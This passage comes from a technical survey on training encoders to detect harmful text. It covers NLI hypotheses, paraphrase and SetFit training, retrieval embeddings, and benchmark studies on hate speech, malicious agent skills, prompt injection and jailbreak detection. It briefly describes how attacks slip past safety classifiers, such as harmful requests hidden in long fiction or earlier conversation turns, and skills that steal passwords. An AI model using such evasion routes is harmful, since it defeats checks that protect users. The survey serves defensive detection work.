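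With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags only the first line, without any labelled examples of guilt. If the developer has labels, they can continue training with the same loss, using entailment as the correct class for harmful messages and contradiction for harmless ones. The loss on the guilt line would start at −ln 0.71, or about 0.34.

The definition provides information that would otherwise have to come from labels. Suppose a developer trains an ordinary classifier on ten guilt-tripping messages, all between couples. The labels are only ones and zeros, so "mentions love" may fit them as well as "uses guilt" does, and a classifier that learned the first rule would miss the line about money in pair C. The hypothesis states the intended rule directly, but this only works if the backbone already associates the word "guilt" with the kinds of things people say to induce it.

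Malik, Kumar and Vepa (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Natural Language Inference Based Setup*, indicate how much a class name can contribute. They trained BERT to decide whether a user's request matches the name of an intent, using 48 intents for training and 16 new ones for testing. F1 was 75.5% with no examples of the new intents and 79.0% with one example of each. The best of four rival methods, which match requests to labelled examples, reached 40.6% with one example and 69.6% with five. Malik and colleagues used the premise-and-hypothesis format but no entailment dataset, so their gains cannot come from training on NLI. Some of the lead may come from processing the two texts together, because the experiment does not separate that effect from the use of names.

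*Less Annotating, More Classifying* (Laurer, van Atteveldt and colleagues, 2024) shows the contribution of NLI training more clearly. It compares DeBERTaV3 with the same model further trained on about 1.3 million NLI pairs, using eight classification tasks from political science. Averaged over training sets of 100 to 2,500 texts, plain DeBERTaV3 beat a word-count classifier by 10.3 points of macro-F1, and the NLI version beat it by 14.6, so roughly 70% of the improvement did not require NLI training. The NLI version did about as well with 500 texts as the word-count classifier did with 5,000, but its lead over plain DeBERTaV3 had disappeared by about 2,000 texts.

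Laurer and colleagues also found that natural language inference worked better for concepts that fit into a short sentence, such as a party's stance on the military, than for broad ones such as traditional morality. "Uses guilt" should therefore make a better hypothesis than "is manipulative", which covers many kinds of conduct.

In *Political DEBATE* (2024), Burnham, Kahn and colleagues tested how well NLI models learn from small samples. They took DeBERTaV3 models already trained on NLI and trained them further on about 200,000 political documents paired with 852 hypotheses. One test was to find tweets that played down the threat of COVID-19, including anti-mask rhetoric, comparisons with flu and claims of faked death counts. The hypothesis was "The author of this tweet does not believe COVID is dangerous." The larger model's correlation with the true labels was 0.67 after 10 labelled tweets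 and 0.69 after 25. An earlier classifier, trained on about 2,000 tweets with an extensive search for good settings, had reached 0.66.

These margins are small, and the earlier classifier used a different backbone. The figure of 10 to 25 documents also counts only the last stage of training. The models had already learned from thousands of political opinions, and the 200,000 documents included hate speech and toxicity data. A developer working on a harm unlike anything in those data will probably need more labels. The smaller model did not match the earlier classifier even with 100 tweets, but in a revised version of the study, with twice as many random samples, both model sizes reached human-level F1 after 25 tweets.

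### Tests on harmful text

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Natural Language Inference for Hate Speech Detection*, Goldzycher, Preisig and colleagues (2023) tested the approach on social media posts in Arabic, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. They gave a multilingual encoder 0, 20, 200 or 2,000 labelled posts in the target language, used "This text is hate speech" as the hypothesis, and averaged ten runs per setting. NLI training outperformed direct fine-tuning in nearly every case, and the gains were largest with few labels. Encoders pretrained on a single language performed better before NLI training was added, and it helped them only on HateCheck, a suite of deliberately difficult examples.

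A simpler method, fine-tuning the multilingual encoder first on at least 20,000 English hate speech examples, beat NLI in every comparison. In Spanish, for example, it raised macro-F1 from 0.40 to 0.66 with 20 labels and from 0.61 to 0.75 with 200. Adding NLI to the English data brought minor gains with 0 or 20 labels and none beyond that. Teams should probably train first on a large labelled dataset for a closely related harm if they have one, and use NLI if they don't.

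Goldzycher and colleagues also combined several hypotheses to filter out common errors. One rule labeled a post as not hateful unless the model classified it as being about a protected characteristic such as religion. Another was meant to identify posts that quote hate speech to condemn it. The rules clearly helped on HateCheck but mostly lowered scores on ordinary posts. They came from a study of errors on the English version of HateCheck, so they were already suited to that test.

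*SkillScreen* (Huang, Quan et al., 2026) is the closest recent test for misuse. It screened agent skills, which are instruction files that an AI agent loads to carry out tasks. Some publicly shared skills steal passwords or run harmful code. The study used a 2-billion-parameter Qwen language model already trained on NLI, with the hypothesis "This AI agent skill is malicious". Without training on labelled skills, the model caught only 4% of the malicious ones, with an AUC of 0.678. After training on 6,814 skills, it caught 95.6% of those from unfamiliar attack families, with a false positive rate of 3.3%. A word-count classifier caught 94.6%, with a false positive rate of 8.9%.

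Huang and colleagues then removed one part of the method at a time. One version kept the NLI-trained model but used an unrelated hypothesis, and the other started from the ordinary Qwen model with a new head. The table gives false positive rates. For the two smaller training sets, recall was 93–95% throughout.

| Labelled skills | NLI training and matching hypothesis | The two alternatives |
|---:|---:|---:|
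| 1,704 | 7.8% | 16.1–19.2% |
| 3,407 | 3.1% | 6.2–6.7% |
| 6,814 | 3.3% | 3.3–4.1% |

This comparison is unusually well controlled, since the ordinary Qwen model has the same architecture and size. With all the labels, the advantage nearly vanishes, as it did in the political tasks. On the smallest training set, which at 681 skills is the closest to a few hundred labels, the matching hypothesis raised AUC from 0.755 to 0.850 compared with the unrelated one and scored higher in all nine paired runs. NLI training raised AUC only from 0.807 to 0.850 on average and scored higher in five of eight pairs, which could easily be chance. Together with the intent experiments, this suggests that with very few labels, a good definition may matter more than earlier training on entailment.

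Each model trained on its data only once, so the models with fewer labels also had fewer updates. Longer training might narrow the gaps in the table.

### Matching against examples, and sentence embeddings

A harm that is hard to define may still be easy to show with examples. *Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference* (2020) uses a labelled example as the hypothesis instead of a definition. The model processes a new message together with each stored example, estimates whether they belong to the same class, and assigns the class of the best match. If no match scores above a threshold, the model treats the message as outside all known classes.

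Pairing the examples also produces more training data. N classes with K examples each give N × K × (K − 1) ordered pairs from the same class, so 15 classes with five examples each yield 300 matching pairs from 75 messages. The method would need adapting for harm detection, because two harmless messages may have nothing in common. A detector could compare messages only with known harmful ones.

The study compared this with sentence embeddings from SBERT, an encoder that is trained on NLI pairs and processes the two texts in each pair separately. SBERT's loss depends directly on the sentence embeddings, which word prediction leaves untrained. (The section on paraphrase training explains contrastive training, a common way to train embeddings directly.) The accuracies below are for 15 banking intents with five examples each.

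| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Weighted word counts | 59.2% |
| SBERT embeddings, no training on the intents | 64.4% |
| SBERT embeddings, trained on the intents | 78.4% |
| Paired texts, without NLI | 83.4% |
| Paired texts, after NLI | 88.6% |

Without training on the intents, the NLI embeddings beat word counts by only five points, but by 19 points on the full set of 150 intents. Processing the texts together worked much better, and NLI pretraining improved that method by five points. With ten examples per intent, NLI pretraining added 1.6 points for banking and nothing for credit cards.

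These are requests to a customer service system, and the speaker has no reason to hide their purpose. Embeddings trained on NLI pairs may also miss what manipulative messages have in common. "If you loved me, you would stay" does not entail "After all I've paid for, you owe me this", so NLI training does not train the backbone to place these two lines of pair C close together. A hypothesis about guilt could connect them, but an embedding of the message alone is computed without that hypothesis.

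### Objections

A detector that relies on one hypothesis might give different results when the hypothesis is reworded. Burnham and colleagues tried to prevent this by having GPT-4o write synonymous versions of their hypotheses. With some word substitutions, this expanded the 852 originals to 2,834 phrasings. In the skill-screening experiments, Huang and colleagues measured the false positive rate at a threshold that caught 99% of malicious skills. It was 22.6% with the original hypothesis, 21.0% with a paraphrase, 28.9% with an unrelated sentence and 44.7% with no hypothesis. Only the last was clearly worse than the original. The content of the hypothesis thus seems to matter more than its phrasing, but Huang and colleagues tried only one paraphrase, and their models could use thousands of labels to adapt to it. A developer without labels can't check whether a particular wording works.

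A model can also do fairly well on NLI by measuring word overlap, because a hypothesis that repeats the words of its premise is often true. Such a model would tend to flag "I don't want to use guilt to get my way" and miss "If you loved me, you would stay", which shares no words with the hypothesis. Training on pairs like the one about Marguerite discourages this shortcut but doesn't rule it out. Insensitivity to small differences can cause serious errors in skill screening. In one group of test skills, the harmless and malicious versions followed the same template and differed only in their commands, with one checking disk space and the other deleting files. The trained detector flagged all 90 harmless versions along with all 90 malicious ones. An encoder without NLI training made the same mistake, so NLI training neither caused nor prevented it. GPT-5.5, prompted to judge the same skills,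 flagged none of the harmless versions.

The amount of computation depends on how many hypotheses the detector needs, because each one requires another pass through the model. A single definition of harm needs only one pass. *GLiGuard* (2026), a safety classifier, distinguishes 11 jailbreak strategies, which are ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its restrictions. Testing each as a separate hypothesis would take 11 passes per message, while a set of linear probes could share one. Matching against examples is slower still, and the nearest-neighbour method took about 1.5 seconds per message with 1,500 stored requests. Using embeddings to select the 20 closest examples first reduced this to 41 milliseconds, and accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 91.2%.

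The hardest objection to answer is that entailment depends on what a text establishes, while misuse and manipulation often depend on what the speaker wants. Since "If you loved me, you would stay" could be sincere, a careful annotator might label the guilt hypothesis neutral. Burnham and colleagues advise using NLI without further training only when the text alone settles the label, and the text often doesn't settle intent. *GLiGuard*, which also receives its categories as written definitions, missed harmful requests inside long fictional stories, as well as prompts that were harmful only in light of the earlier conversation.

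Developers can avoid part of the problem by choosing hypotheses about conduct, such as "uses guilt", instead of motives, and by including earlier messages in the premise. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) uses NLI models to check whether passages of untrusted text are consistent with what the user asked an AI system to do. An instruction can be suspicious simply because it doesn't fit the request, so the method doesn't need a definition of malice. This works for injected instructions because there is a trusted request to compare them with, which a conversation between two people lacks. There appears to be no published test of NLI classifiers on manipulative dialogue.

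## Paraphrase training

Paraphrase training adjusts an encoder so that texts with the same meaning get similar embeddings. The training data are matched pairs, such as two wordings of one question. Unlike word prediction, paraphrase training trains the embeddings directly, so a probe can use them straight away. The embeddings could still work poorly for detecting manipulation, because two texts can make the same point while only one pressures the reader.

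### Training on matched pairs

Most paraphrase encoders follow the design of Sentence-BERT (the SBERT of the previous section), which Nils Reimers and Iryna Gurevych introduced in 2019. Sentence-BERT embeds each text separately, so comparing 10,000 texts with one another takes 10,000 passes through the encoder. Zheng, Rana and Stolcke (2024) explain in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* that plain BERT has to process the two texts of each pair together, which would take about 50 million passes.

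The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular:

s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Later models commonly use a contrastive loss with in-batch negatives. A batch contains N matched pairs (aᵢ, bᵢ). For each text aᵢ, the match is bᵢ, and the partners of all the other texts in the batch serve as mismatches, so nobody has to label any mismatches. If sᵢⱼ is the similarity of aᵢ and bⱼ, the loss is

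L = − (1/N) Σ (i = 1 to N) log [exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σ (j = 1 to N) exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)]

The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the result. Here is the calculation for "If you loved me, you would stay" in a batch of three, with made-up similarities and a temperature of 0.1.

| Candidate | Role | Similarity | exp(s/τ) | Probability |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "You'd stay if you really loved me" | Match | 0.8 | 2,981 | 0.88 |
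| "I'd like you to stay, but it's your choice" | Mismatch | 0.6 | 403 | 0.12 |
| "After all I've paid for, you owe me this" | Mismatch | 0.2 | 7 | 0.002 |

The loss for this text is −ln 0.88, or about 0.13. Nearly all of it comes from the polite request. A small reduction in that line's similarity lowers the loss about 55 times as much as the same reduction for the line about money.

Without the polite request in the batch, the loss would be only about 0.002, and training would barely change the embeddings. Batches usually consist of random pairs, so most mismatches are about a different subject and an encoder can reject them by topic alone. Developers can deliberately add mismatches that are similar, called hard negatives, which are more common in retrieval training.

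### What the loss keeps and what it may discard

Paraphrase training mainly helps a detector by letting one labelled message cover many rewordings. "Someone who loved me wouldn't leave" shares only two words with "If you loved me, you would stay", but a good paraphrase encoder should place them close together, and a probe would then score them alike. Rewording a harmful request should also be less effective at evading the detector. The training may also help with Pair A, because "How do I stop a running Python script?" paraphrases the harmless question but not the one about killing a person.

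Pair C is harder because its two guilt lines make different claims, so a paraphrase collection would not match them. If both lines are in the same batch, the loss weakly pushes them apart. A probe would probably need labelled examples of both kinds of guilt.

For pair B, the result depends on how loosely the training data define a paraphrase. If an annotator accepted "Please stay if you love me" as a rewording of "If you loved me, you would stay", the loss would reward nearly identical embeddings for a plea and an accusation, and a probe could hardly tell them apart. In an example from Sun and colleagues, "Bart managed to pass the test" implies that his success was unexpected. Pairing that sentence with "Bart passed the test" as a paraphrase would train an encoder to ignore the implication.

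Machine-written paraphrases may remove even more information about style. *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* (2020) describes a paraphrase generator that strongly normalized the style of the sentences it rewrote. An encoder trained to match the originals with such rewrites would learn to disregard style, although the experiment was on text generation, not embeddings. This is consistent with an older result from *Towards Universal Paraphrastic Sentence Embeddings* (2015), where expanding frozen paraphrase vectors from 300 to 2,400 numbers clearly improved results on similarity and entailment but not on sentiment. Those embeddings were averages of word vectors, so the result is weak evidence about current encoders.

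In *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders*, Mohr, Dujany and colleagues (2026) tested whether all-mpnet-base-v2 places a term's embedding closer to its correct definition than to a negated one. This is a general sentence encoder whose contrastive training covered more than paraphrases. The frozen encoder had an AUC of 0.470, slightly worse than guessing. After training on 3.3 million synonym and definition pairs, with deliberately wrong definitions as extra mismatches, the AUC was 0.980. An embedding can therefore represent negation well, but the encoder's original training did not achieve this. A manipulation detector needs to represent negation to tell "You owe me this" from "You don't owe me this", though results on dictionary definitions may not carry over to personal messages.

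### SetFit

A developer with a few labels can correct some of these problems by training the encoder on pairs from the labelled data. Tunstall, Reimers and colleagues (2022) proposed a method for this, SetFit, in *Efficient Few-Shot Learning Without Prompts*. It works as follows:

1. Start with a pretrained sentence encoder.
2. Form pairs of labelled texts. The target similarity is 1 if both texts have the same label and 0 otherwise.
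3. Fine-tune the encoder to bring the cosine similarities closer to those targets.
4. Compute embeddings of the original labelled texts with the tuned encoder and fit a logistic regression to them.
5. To classify a new text, compute its embedding and apply the logistic regression.

Eight examples in each of two classes make 16 texts and 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 possible pairs. Each class provides 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 matched pairs, so 56 pairs are matched and the other 64 are unmatched. In their experiments, Tunstall and colleagues sampled 20 matched and 20 unmatched pairs per class rather than using every possible pair. Pairing gives the encoder more to train on, but the information still comes from 16 human judgements.

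SetFit does not need in-batch negatives, because the labels show which pairs are mismatches. Its usual loss is the squared difference between the similarity *s* and the target *y*:

L = (s − y)²

If both guilt lines in pair C are labelled "manipulative" and their similarity is 0.2, the loss is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, and training pulls them together. This reverses the effect of paraphrase training on that pair. The benefit may not extend to forms of guilt that are missing from the labelled sample. SetFit also pulls all the harmless texts together, even when they have nothing else in common.

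Tunstall and colleagues compared SetFit with ordinary fine-tuning. SetFit used a paraphrase-trained MPNet encoder with 110 million parameters, while the fine-tuned model was RoBERTa-large, which is about three times the size. The scores below are averages over ten random training samples. The measure varies by dataset, and the overall average leaves out news topics.

| Dataset | RoBERTa, 8 per class | SetFit, 8 per class | RoBERTa, 64 per class | SetFit, 64 per class |
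|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Film reviews, five grades | 33.5 | 43.6 | 45.9 | 51.9 |
| Counterfactual statements | 9.2 | 40.3 | 52.8 | 61.9 |
| Product reviews | 58.8 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 90.4 |
| Emotions | 28.7 | 48.8 | 65.0 | 76.2 |
| Spam | 85.0 | 90.1 | 95.9 | 96.1 |
| News topics | 81.7 | 82.9 | 88.4 | 88.0 |
| Average without news | 43.0 | 62.3 | 69.7 | 75.3 |

SetFit's average lead falls from 19.3 points with 8 examples per class to 5.6 with 64. On spam, the task closest to misuse detection, it falls from 5.1 points to 0.2. The spam comparison may favor SetFit slightly, because the study's appendix lists that dataset among those used to choose SetFit's settings.

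The comparison does not show how much paraphrase training contributed, because the backbone, its size and the fine-tuning method all differ. Some of RoBERTa's few labelled examples were also set aside for validation. SetFit has a clearer advantage in training time and cost. Training it on 8 examples per class took about 30 seconds and cost $0.025, while T-Few, a method that adapts a 3-billion-parameter language model, took about 700 seconds and cost $0.70. T-Few's average score was only slightly higher, at 63.4.

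On RAFT, a set of eleven practical tasks with 50 labelled examples each, the MPNet version averaged 66.9, compared with 62.7 for GPT-3 and 73.5 for the human baseline. Detecting hate speech on Twitter seems to have been the hardest of these tasks. *Like a Good Nearest Neighbor* (Bates and Gurevych, 2023) reports that it was then the only one on which no system had passed the human baseline.

*Contrast Is All You Need* (Kilic, Bex and Gatt, 2023) compared SetFit with ordinary fine-tuning on the same backbone, so differences between backbones could not affect the results. The backbone was LegalBERT, an encoder pretrained on legal text by word prediction, and the task was to classify contract provisions into 100 types. SetFit reached a macro-F1 of 0.635 with 400 examples, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 0.515 with 4,933. With more data, SetFit reached 0.710 with 1,600 examples and ordinary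 fine-tuning reached 0.671 with 18,734. This suggests that training on labelled pairs can help even if the backbone has had no paraphrase training.

However, Kilic and colleagues used a single random seed and one pass over the training data for each method. One pass is very short for ordinary fine-tuning, and Tunstall and colleagues allowed their RoBERTa baseline 25 to 75 passes. SetFit's remaining advantage was also mostly in rare classes. When every provision counted equally, the two methods scored almost the same, at 0.721 and 0.719.

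### Content moderation with 100 to 1,000 labels

Bates and Gurevych tested SetFit at the sample sizes a safety team is more likely to have. They started with 100 labelled examples and added 100 at a time up to 1,000, using five random samples and several mixes of harmful and harmless text. They also proposed LAGONN, which finds the training example closest to each text and, before the encoder processes the text, appends that example's label and distance. A new comment might end with "toxic 0.7" if its nearest neighbour in the training data is toxic.

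The scores below are average precision (a summary of precision across all thresholds) multiplied by 100, for balanced labels. One task was to find counterfactual statements in product reviews, such as "They are much bigger than I thought they would be", and the other was to find insincere questions on Quora.

| Method | Counterfactual, 100 | 500 | 1,000 | Insincere, 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
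| Frozen paraphrase encoder with a probe | 52.4 | 64.7 | 67.5 | 47.5 | 52.4 | 55.3 |
| SetFit, encoder tuned on the first 100 only | 73.8 | 79.2 | 80.1 | 43.5 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| SetFit, encoder tuned at every step | 73.8 | 69.8 | 64.1 | 43.5 | 47.1 | 48.5 |
| LAGONN, encoder tuned on the first 100 only | 76.0 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 42.8 | 54.1 | 56.3 |
| RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned at every step | 73.6 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 47.1 | 52.1 | 55.7 |

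SetFit's large advantage over ordinary fine-tuning disappears in this comparison. With 100 balanced examples, it matches RoBERTa-base on counterfactual statements and trails it by 3.6 points on insincere questions. This comparison is fairer than the one with RoBERTa-large because the two backbones are close in size, although their pretraining still differs.

The frozen encoder did well on only one task, detecting insincere questions, where its probe matched fine-tuned RoBERTa. But Bates and Gurevych point out that the encoder's pretraining included data similar to Quora questions. On counterfactual statements, tuning the encoder on 100 labels added 21 points. Evidently, a probe could not easily detect from the frozen embeddings that a sentence described something that had not happened, much as the encoder in the dictionary test failed to capture negation.

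On balanced counterfactual data, SetFit fell from 73.8 to 64.1 as its encoder trained on more examples, but it rose to 80.1 when Bates and Gurevych froze the encoder after the first 100 and retrained only the classifier. The counterfactual task does not involve harm, but they saw a similar plateau or decline on toxic comments. They suspect the cause is SetFit's loss, which pushes apart every two texts with different labels. RoBERTa, which they trained with an ordinary classification loss, kept improving.

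The result reversed when the sample had very few positive examples. Tuning at every step raised the counterfactual score from 22.3 to 68.6, while freezing the encoder after the first 100 examples left it at 42.3, probably because those 100 contained too few positives to learn from. Bates and Gurevych recommend tuning on 50 to 100 examples per class when the classes are balanced, then freezing the encoder and fitting the classifier to all the labels. A developer can often assemble a balanced training set even if harmful messages are rare in use.

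LAGONN itself brought modest gains. With all 1,000 labels available and the encoder frozen after the first 100 examples, it beat SetFit by 1.3 points on counterfactual statements and 0.8 on insincere questions. The stopping rule is more useful for a small team and takes no extra effort to apply.

### Tests on safety data

Zheng and colleagues used Sentence-BERT to build a 67-million-parameter safety classifier for prompts. They fine-tuned the encoder on 8,637 labelled prompts from the first version of Nvidia's Aegis dataset to bring the embeddings of prompts in the same category closer together, then trained a small neural network on the embeddings. The classifier's F1 score was 0.89, matching a 43-billion-parameter Nvidia model and exceeding the 0.85 of the best version of LlamaGuard, a 7-billion-parameter safety classifier.

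The comparison is biased toward the small model because Zheng and colleagues removed every prompt with the ambiguous label "Needs Caution" from their test set, while the larger models' scores come from tests that counted such prompts as unsafe. They also trained their detector on far more than a few hundred labels. Average accuracy was 83.9% when they tuned the encoder on a fifth of the training data and 87.8% when they used all of it.

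The result is not evidence for paraphrase pretraining either, because Zheng and colleagues started from DistilBERT, a small encoder trained on word prediction, and report no experiment comparing it with a paraphrase encoder. They deliberately avoided encoders with NLI training, arguing that contradictory statements usually belong to the same topic, so detecting contradictions would not help and might do harm. This argument assumes that safety is mostly a matter of topic, and pairs A and B show how that assumption can fail.

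Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) tested SetFit with realistically few labels on *AfriHate*, a collection of social media posts in 15 African languages. The task was to label each post as hateful, abusive or neutral. They built SetFit on LaBSE, a multilingual encoder trained to match sentences with their translations, which amounts to paraphrase training across languages. SetFit's macro-F1 averaged 43.2 with 5 examples, 46.2 with 10 and 53.0 with 20. Gemma 2 27B, an open language model given the same numbers of examples in its prompt, scored 57.4, 58.0 and 58.9, and GPT-4o scored 68.7, 70.5 and 71.7.

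SetFit gained much more from additional examples than the prompted models did, so it might overtake Gemma with a few hundred, but Muhammad and colleagues tested at most 20. Encoders for African languages scored in the seventies after fine-tuning on the full training sets, most of which had more than 2,500 posts. The study has no results for ordinary fine-tuning on 5 to 20 examples, so it cannot show whether LaBSE's translation training helped. The prompted models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably widen the gap.

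In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, Qiu and Li (2026) asked whether training on pairs from one safety dataset transfers to others. They tuned all-mpnet-base-v2 on matched and unmatched pairs from each of four datasets, then fitted a linear classifier to the embeddings. On test data from the same source, the classifier was 3.8 to 12.6 points more accurate with the tuned encoder than with the frozen one, and accuracy reached 94.4% on WildGuardMix, a dataset of ordinary and adversarial prompts.

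The detectors did much worse on the other datasets. Accuracy averaged 70.3% over the twelve combinations of training and test source, with a false positive rate of 47.3%. This average is inflated because two of the combinations had some prompts in both the training and test data. Without those two, accuracy averaged about 66%.

Some of the drop could be due to different definitions of harm, since one dataset labels a question together with its answer and the others label only what the user wrote. But the four combinations that involve neither that dataset nor shared prompts also averaged about 67%. Qiu and Li used thousands of labels and one random seed. They give no cross-dataset results for the frozen encoder, so it is unclear whether pair training made transfer worse or just failed to improve it.

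Qiu and Li also replaced the linear classifier with a rule that compares each text with typical harmful and harmless embeddings. Across datasets, this reduced false positives to 32.6% but raised the share of missed harmful texts from 16.7% to 26.1%. They then applied the rule at each turn of a conversation to everything the user had written so far. It flagged none of the 168 completely harmless conversations, but 45% of the 160 that had a harmless purpose and contained harmful or toxic words.

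## Retrieval training

Retrieval training teaches an encoder to match a search query with the passages that answer it. It uses the same contrastive loss as paraphrase training, but the matched texts don't have the same meaning. For example, the encoder learns to match "How can I kill a Python process?" with a page that explains the right command. Many of the embedding models that developers can download or rent have had some retrieval training, usually mixed with other kinds. As a result, there is more safety evidence for these models than for paraphrase encoders, but it is less clear which part of their training explains the results.

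### Queries, passages and hard negatives

A query is usually short and expresses a need, while a passage is longer and contains information. Some retrieval models use a separate encoder for each. Others use one encoder and put a word such as "query" or "passage" in front of the text. A message to a chatbot isn't clearly a query or a passage, so the developer of a detector has to choose which to treat it as, and the choice can change the embedding.

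Retrieval training also relies heavily on hard negatives, passages that look relevant but don't answer the query. Developers usually find them by running the query through an existing search system and taking highly ranked passages that nobody has marked as answers. The example below uses made-up similarities for the query about killing a Python process and a temperature of 0.1.

| Passage | Role | Similarity | exp(s/τ) |
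|---|---|---:|---:|
| How to stop a running process | Match | 0.8 | 2,981 |
| How to start a process in Python | Hard negative | 0.7 | 1,097 |
| How to bake rye bread | Random mismatch | 0.1 | 3 |

With only the bread recipe as a mismatch, the loss is about 0.001, because the encoder can again reject it by topic alone. Adding the hard negative raises the loss to 0.31. The search can also return passages that answer the query but that nobody has labeled as matches, and training then pushes the query and those passages apart.

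Hard negatives teach an encoder to distinguish between passages on the same subject, but only by differences that affect whether a passage is a good answer. A news report about a phishing campaign and a request to write a phishing email are both about phishing, and either might be relevant to someone searching for information about it. Retrieval training therefore does little to teach an encoder to separate them, which a misuse detector must do.

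Retrieval training should help with pair A. The questions about killing a Python process and killing a person need entirely different passages, and training on hard negatives would make the encoder discount the shared words "How can I kill a". The objective is likely to hurt performance on pairs B and C, because rewarding shared subject matter encourages the encoder to group texts by topic, which puts the line about love next to the polite request to stay and away from the complaint about money. The studies below all concern prompts to chatbots or chatbots' answers, so they provide almost no evidence about pairs B and C.

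### Four embedders for jailbreak detection

In *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, Galinkin and Sablotny (2025) tested whether frozen retrieval embeddings help detect jailbreak prompts. They combined three datasets and removed duplicates, which left 17,085 prompts, 1,580 of them jailbreaks. They used 80% for training and the rest for testing.

Their four embedders differ in more than their training:

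- Meta's embedder is the passage half of a 2020 question-answering system. It is based on BERT and produces 768 numbers.
- Snowflake's is a newer encoder that also produces 768 numbers but accepts up to 8,192 tokens.
- NVE5 is Nvidia's version of E5, a family of retrieval encoders. It produces 1,024 numbers.
- NV-Embed is built on Mistral 7B, a decoder, and had both retrieval and other training. It produces 4,096 numbers.

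Galinkin and Sablotny tried a neural network, two methods based on decision trees, and a nearest-neighbour search on each set of embeddings. One of the tree methods, the random forest, takes a vote among many trees, each trained on a random part of the data. It worked best for every embedder except NV-Embed, where the neural network worked best.

| Embedder and classifier | F1, cross-validation | F1, test | False positive rate | False negative rate |
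|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Snowflake, random forest | 0.974 | 0.833 | 0.9% | 21.9% |
| Meta, random forest | 0.861 | 0.829 | 0.9% | 23.1% |
| NVE5, random forest | 0.971 | 0.824 | 0.9% | 23.8% |
| NV-Embed, neural network | 0.823 | 0.824 | 2.4% | 13.1% |

The test scores differ by less than 0.01. The test set has roughly 320 jailbreaks, so the gap in misses between Snowflake and NVE5 is about six prompts. NV-Embed's detector reached almost the same F1 with far fewer misses but more false alarms, a difference that could come from the threshold alone.

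The cross-validation scores, which come from repeatedly holding out part of the data, would have suggested a clear ranking. But Snowflake and NVE5 scored about 0.14 lower on the test set than in cross-validation, while NV-Embed's score didn't drop. The drop is strange because the test prompts are a random sample from the same pool, and Galinkin and Sablotny don't explain it.

They also compared their two detectors with the most permissive licences against three existing ones. PromptGuard is Meta's detector for jailbreaks and prompt injections, and the other two are encoders that outside developers fine-tuned to detect injections. ToxicChat consists of real user prompts, a few of which are jailbreaks, and JailbreakHub is a collection of prompts people shared online. The scores are F1.

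| Detector | Own test set | ToxicChat | JailbreakHub |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Snowflake, random forest | 0.833 | 0.283 | 0.960 |
| NVE5, random forest | 0.824 | 0.333 | 0.619 |
| PromptGuard | 0.452 | 0.529 | 0.303 |
| DeBERTaV3 injection detector | 0.217 | 0.085 | 0.195 |
| ELECTRA injection detector | 0.205 | 0.066 | 0.193 |

Galinkin and Sablotny regard JailbreakHub as the most realistic of the three. They suggest that training a question-answering embedder first and a classifier afterwards works better than fine-tuning the whole encoder. The comparison can't support that conclusion, because the rival detectors were trained on different examples and partly for a different task. Many of JailbreakHub's harmless prompts come from websites where people share instructions for ChatGPT. Some of these instructions assign it a role, and an injection detector could easily mistake them for attacks.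 The ELECTRA detector flagged 97% of the harmless prompts. Galinkin and Sablotny propose freezing the rival encoders and training only new classification layers on the same jailbreaks, but they didn't run that experiment. They also report no text-only baseline.

### Overlap between the training and test data

The score of 0.960 on JailbreakHub is probably inflated, because the test data seems to overlap with the training data. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a framework they call JailbreakHub to gather 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, websites and existing datasets, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The largest training set that Galinkin and Sablotny used also comes from Shen and colleagues and has exactly 1,405 jailbreaks.

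A second match is between JailbreakHub and one of Galinkin and Sablotny's other training sets, from the website Hugging Face. That set contains 666 jailbreaks, and the error rates they report for JailbreakHub fit a test set of 666 jailbreaks and 5,721 other prompts. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026), which appears to use the same Hugging Face set, traces its jailbreaks to Shen and colleagues' collection.

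If the detector had trained on 80% of the JailbreakHub jailbreaks, it might have recognized all of those and missed 21.9% of the rest, which was its miss rate on its own test set. It would then have missed 4.4% overall, close to the reported 4.35%. Only a comparison of the texts could show whether it had trained on them. But the NVE5 detector missed just 0.3% of the jailbreaks and flagged 14.3% of the harmless prompts, which is hard to explain if it had seen most of those prompts in training.

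Some of the training data may also be mislabelled. Galinkin and Sablotny list 15,140 non-jailbreaks from this source, but Shen and colleagues give that number as the total, including jailbreaks. If the error is in the data and not just in the table, some jailbreaks were labelled as both jailbreaks and non-jailbreaks, which could limit every embedder to a similar score.

That leaves ToxicChat as the only convincing out-of-distribution test, and PromptGuard did best on it. PromptGuard caught 81% of the jailbreaks with a false positive rate of 2.0%, while the NVE5 detector caught 70% with a false positive rate of 4.6%. The Snowflake detector caught only about 19% (17 of 91, inferred from the reported rates), but it flagged just 0.2% of the harmless prompts, so a lower threshold would have caught more jailbreaks.

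Prompt length could matter too. Shen and colleagues' jailbreaks average 555 tokens, while the Meta and NVE5 embedders accept at most 512. Unlike Snowflake's embedder, those two would cut off the end of many jailbreaks.

### Changing the embedder or the classifier

*Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks* (Ayub and Majumdar, 2024) compares embedders more cleanly because it tests each of three embedders with each of three classifiers on the same data. It uses 467,057 prompts, 23.5% of them malicious, and holds out a fifth for testing. The embedders are OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the open model gte-large (GTE) and the small sentence encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 (MiniLM). XGBoost is a tree method in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The scores are AUC.

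| Embedder | Numbers per embedding | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 1,536 | 0.637 | 0.726 | 0.764 |
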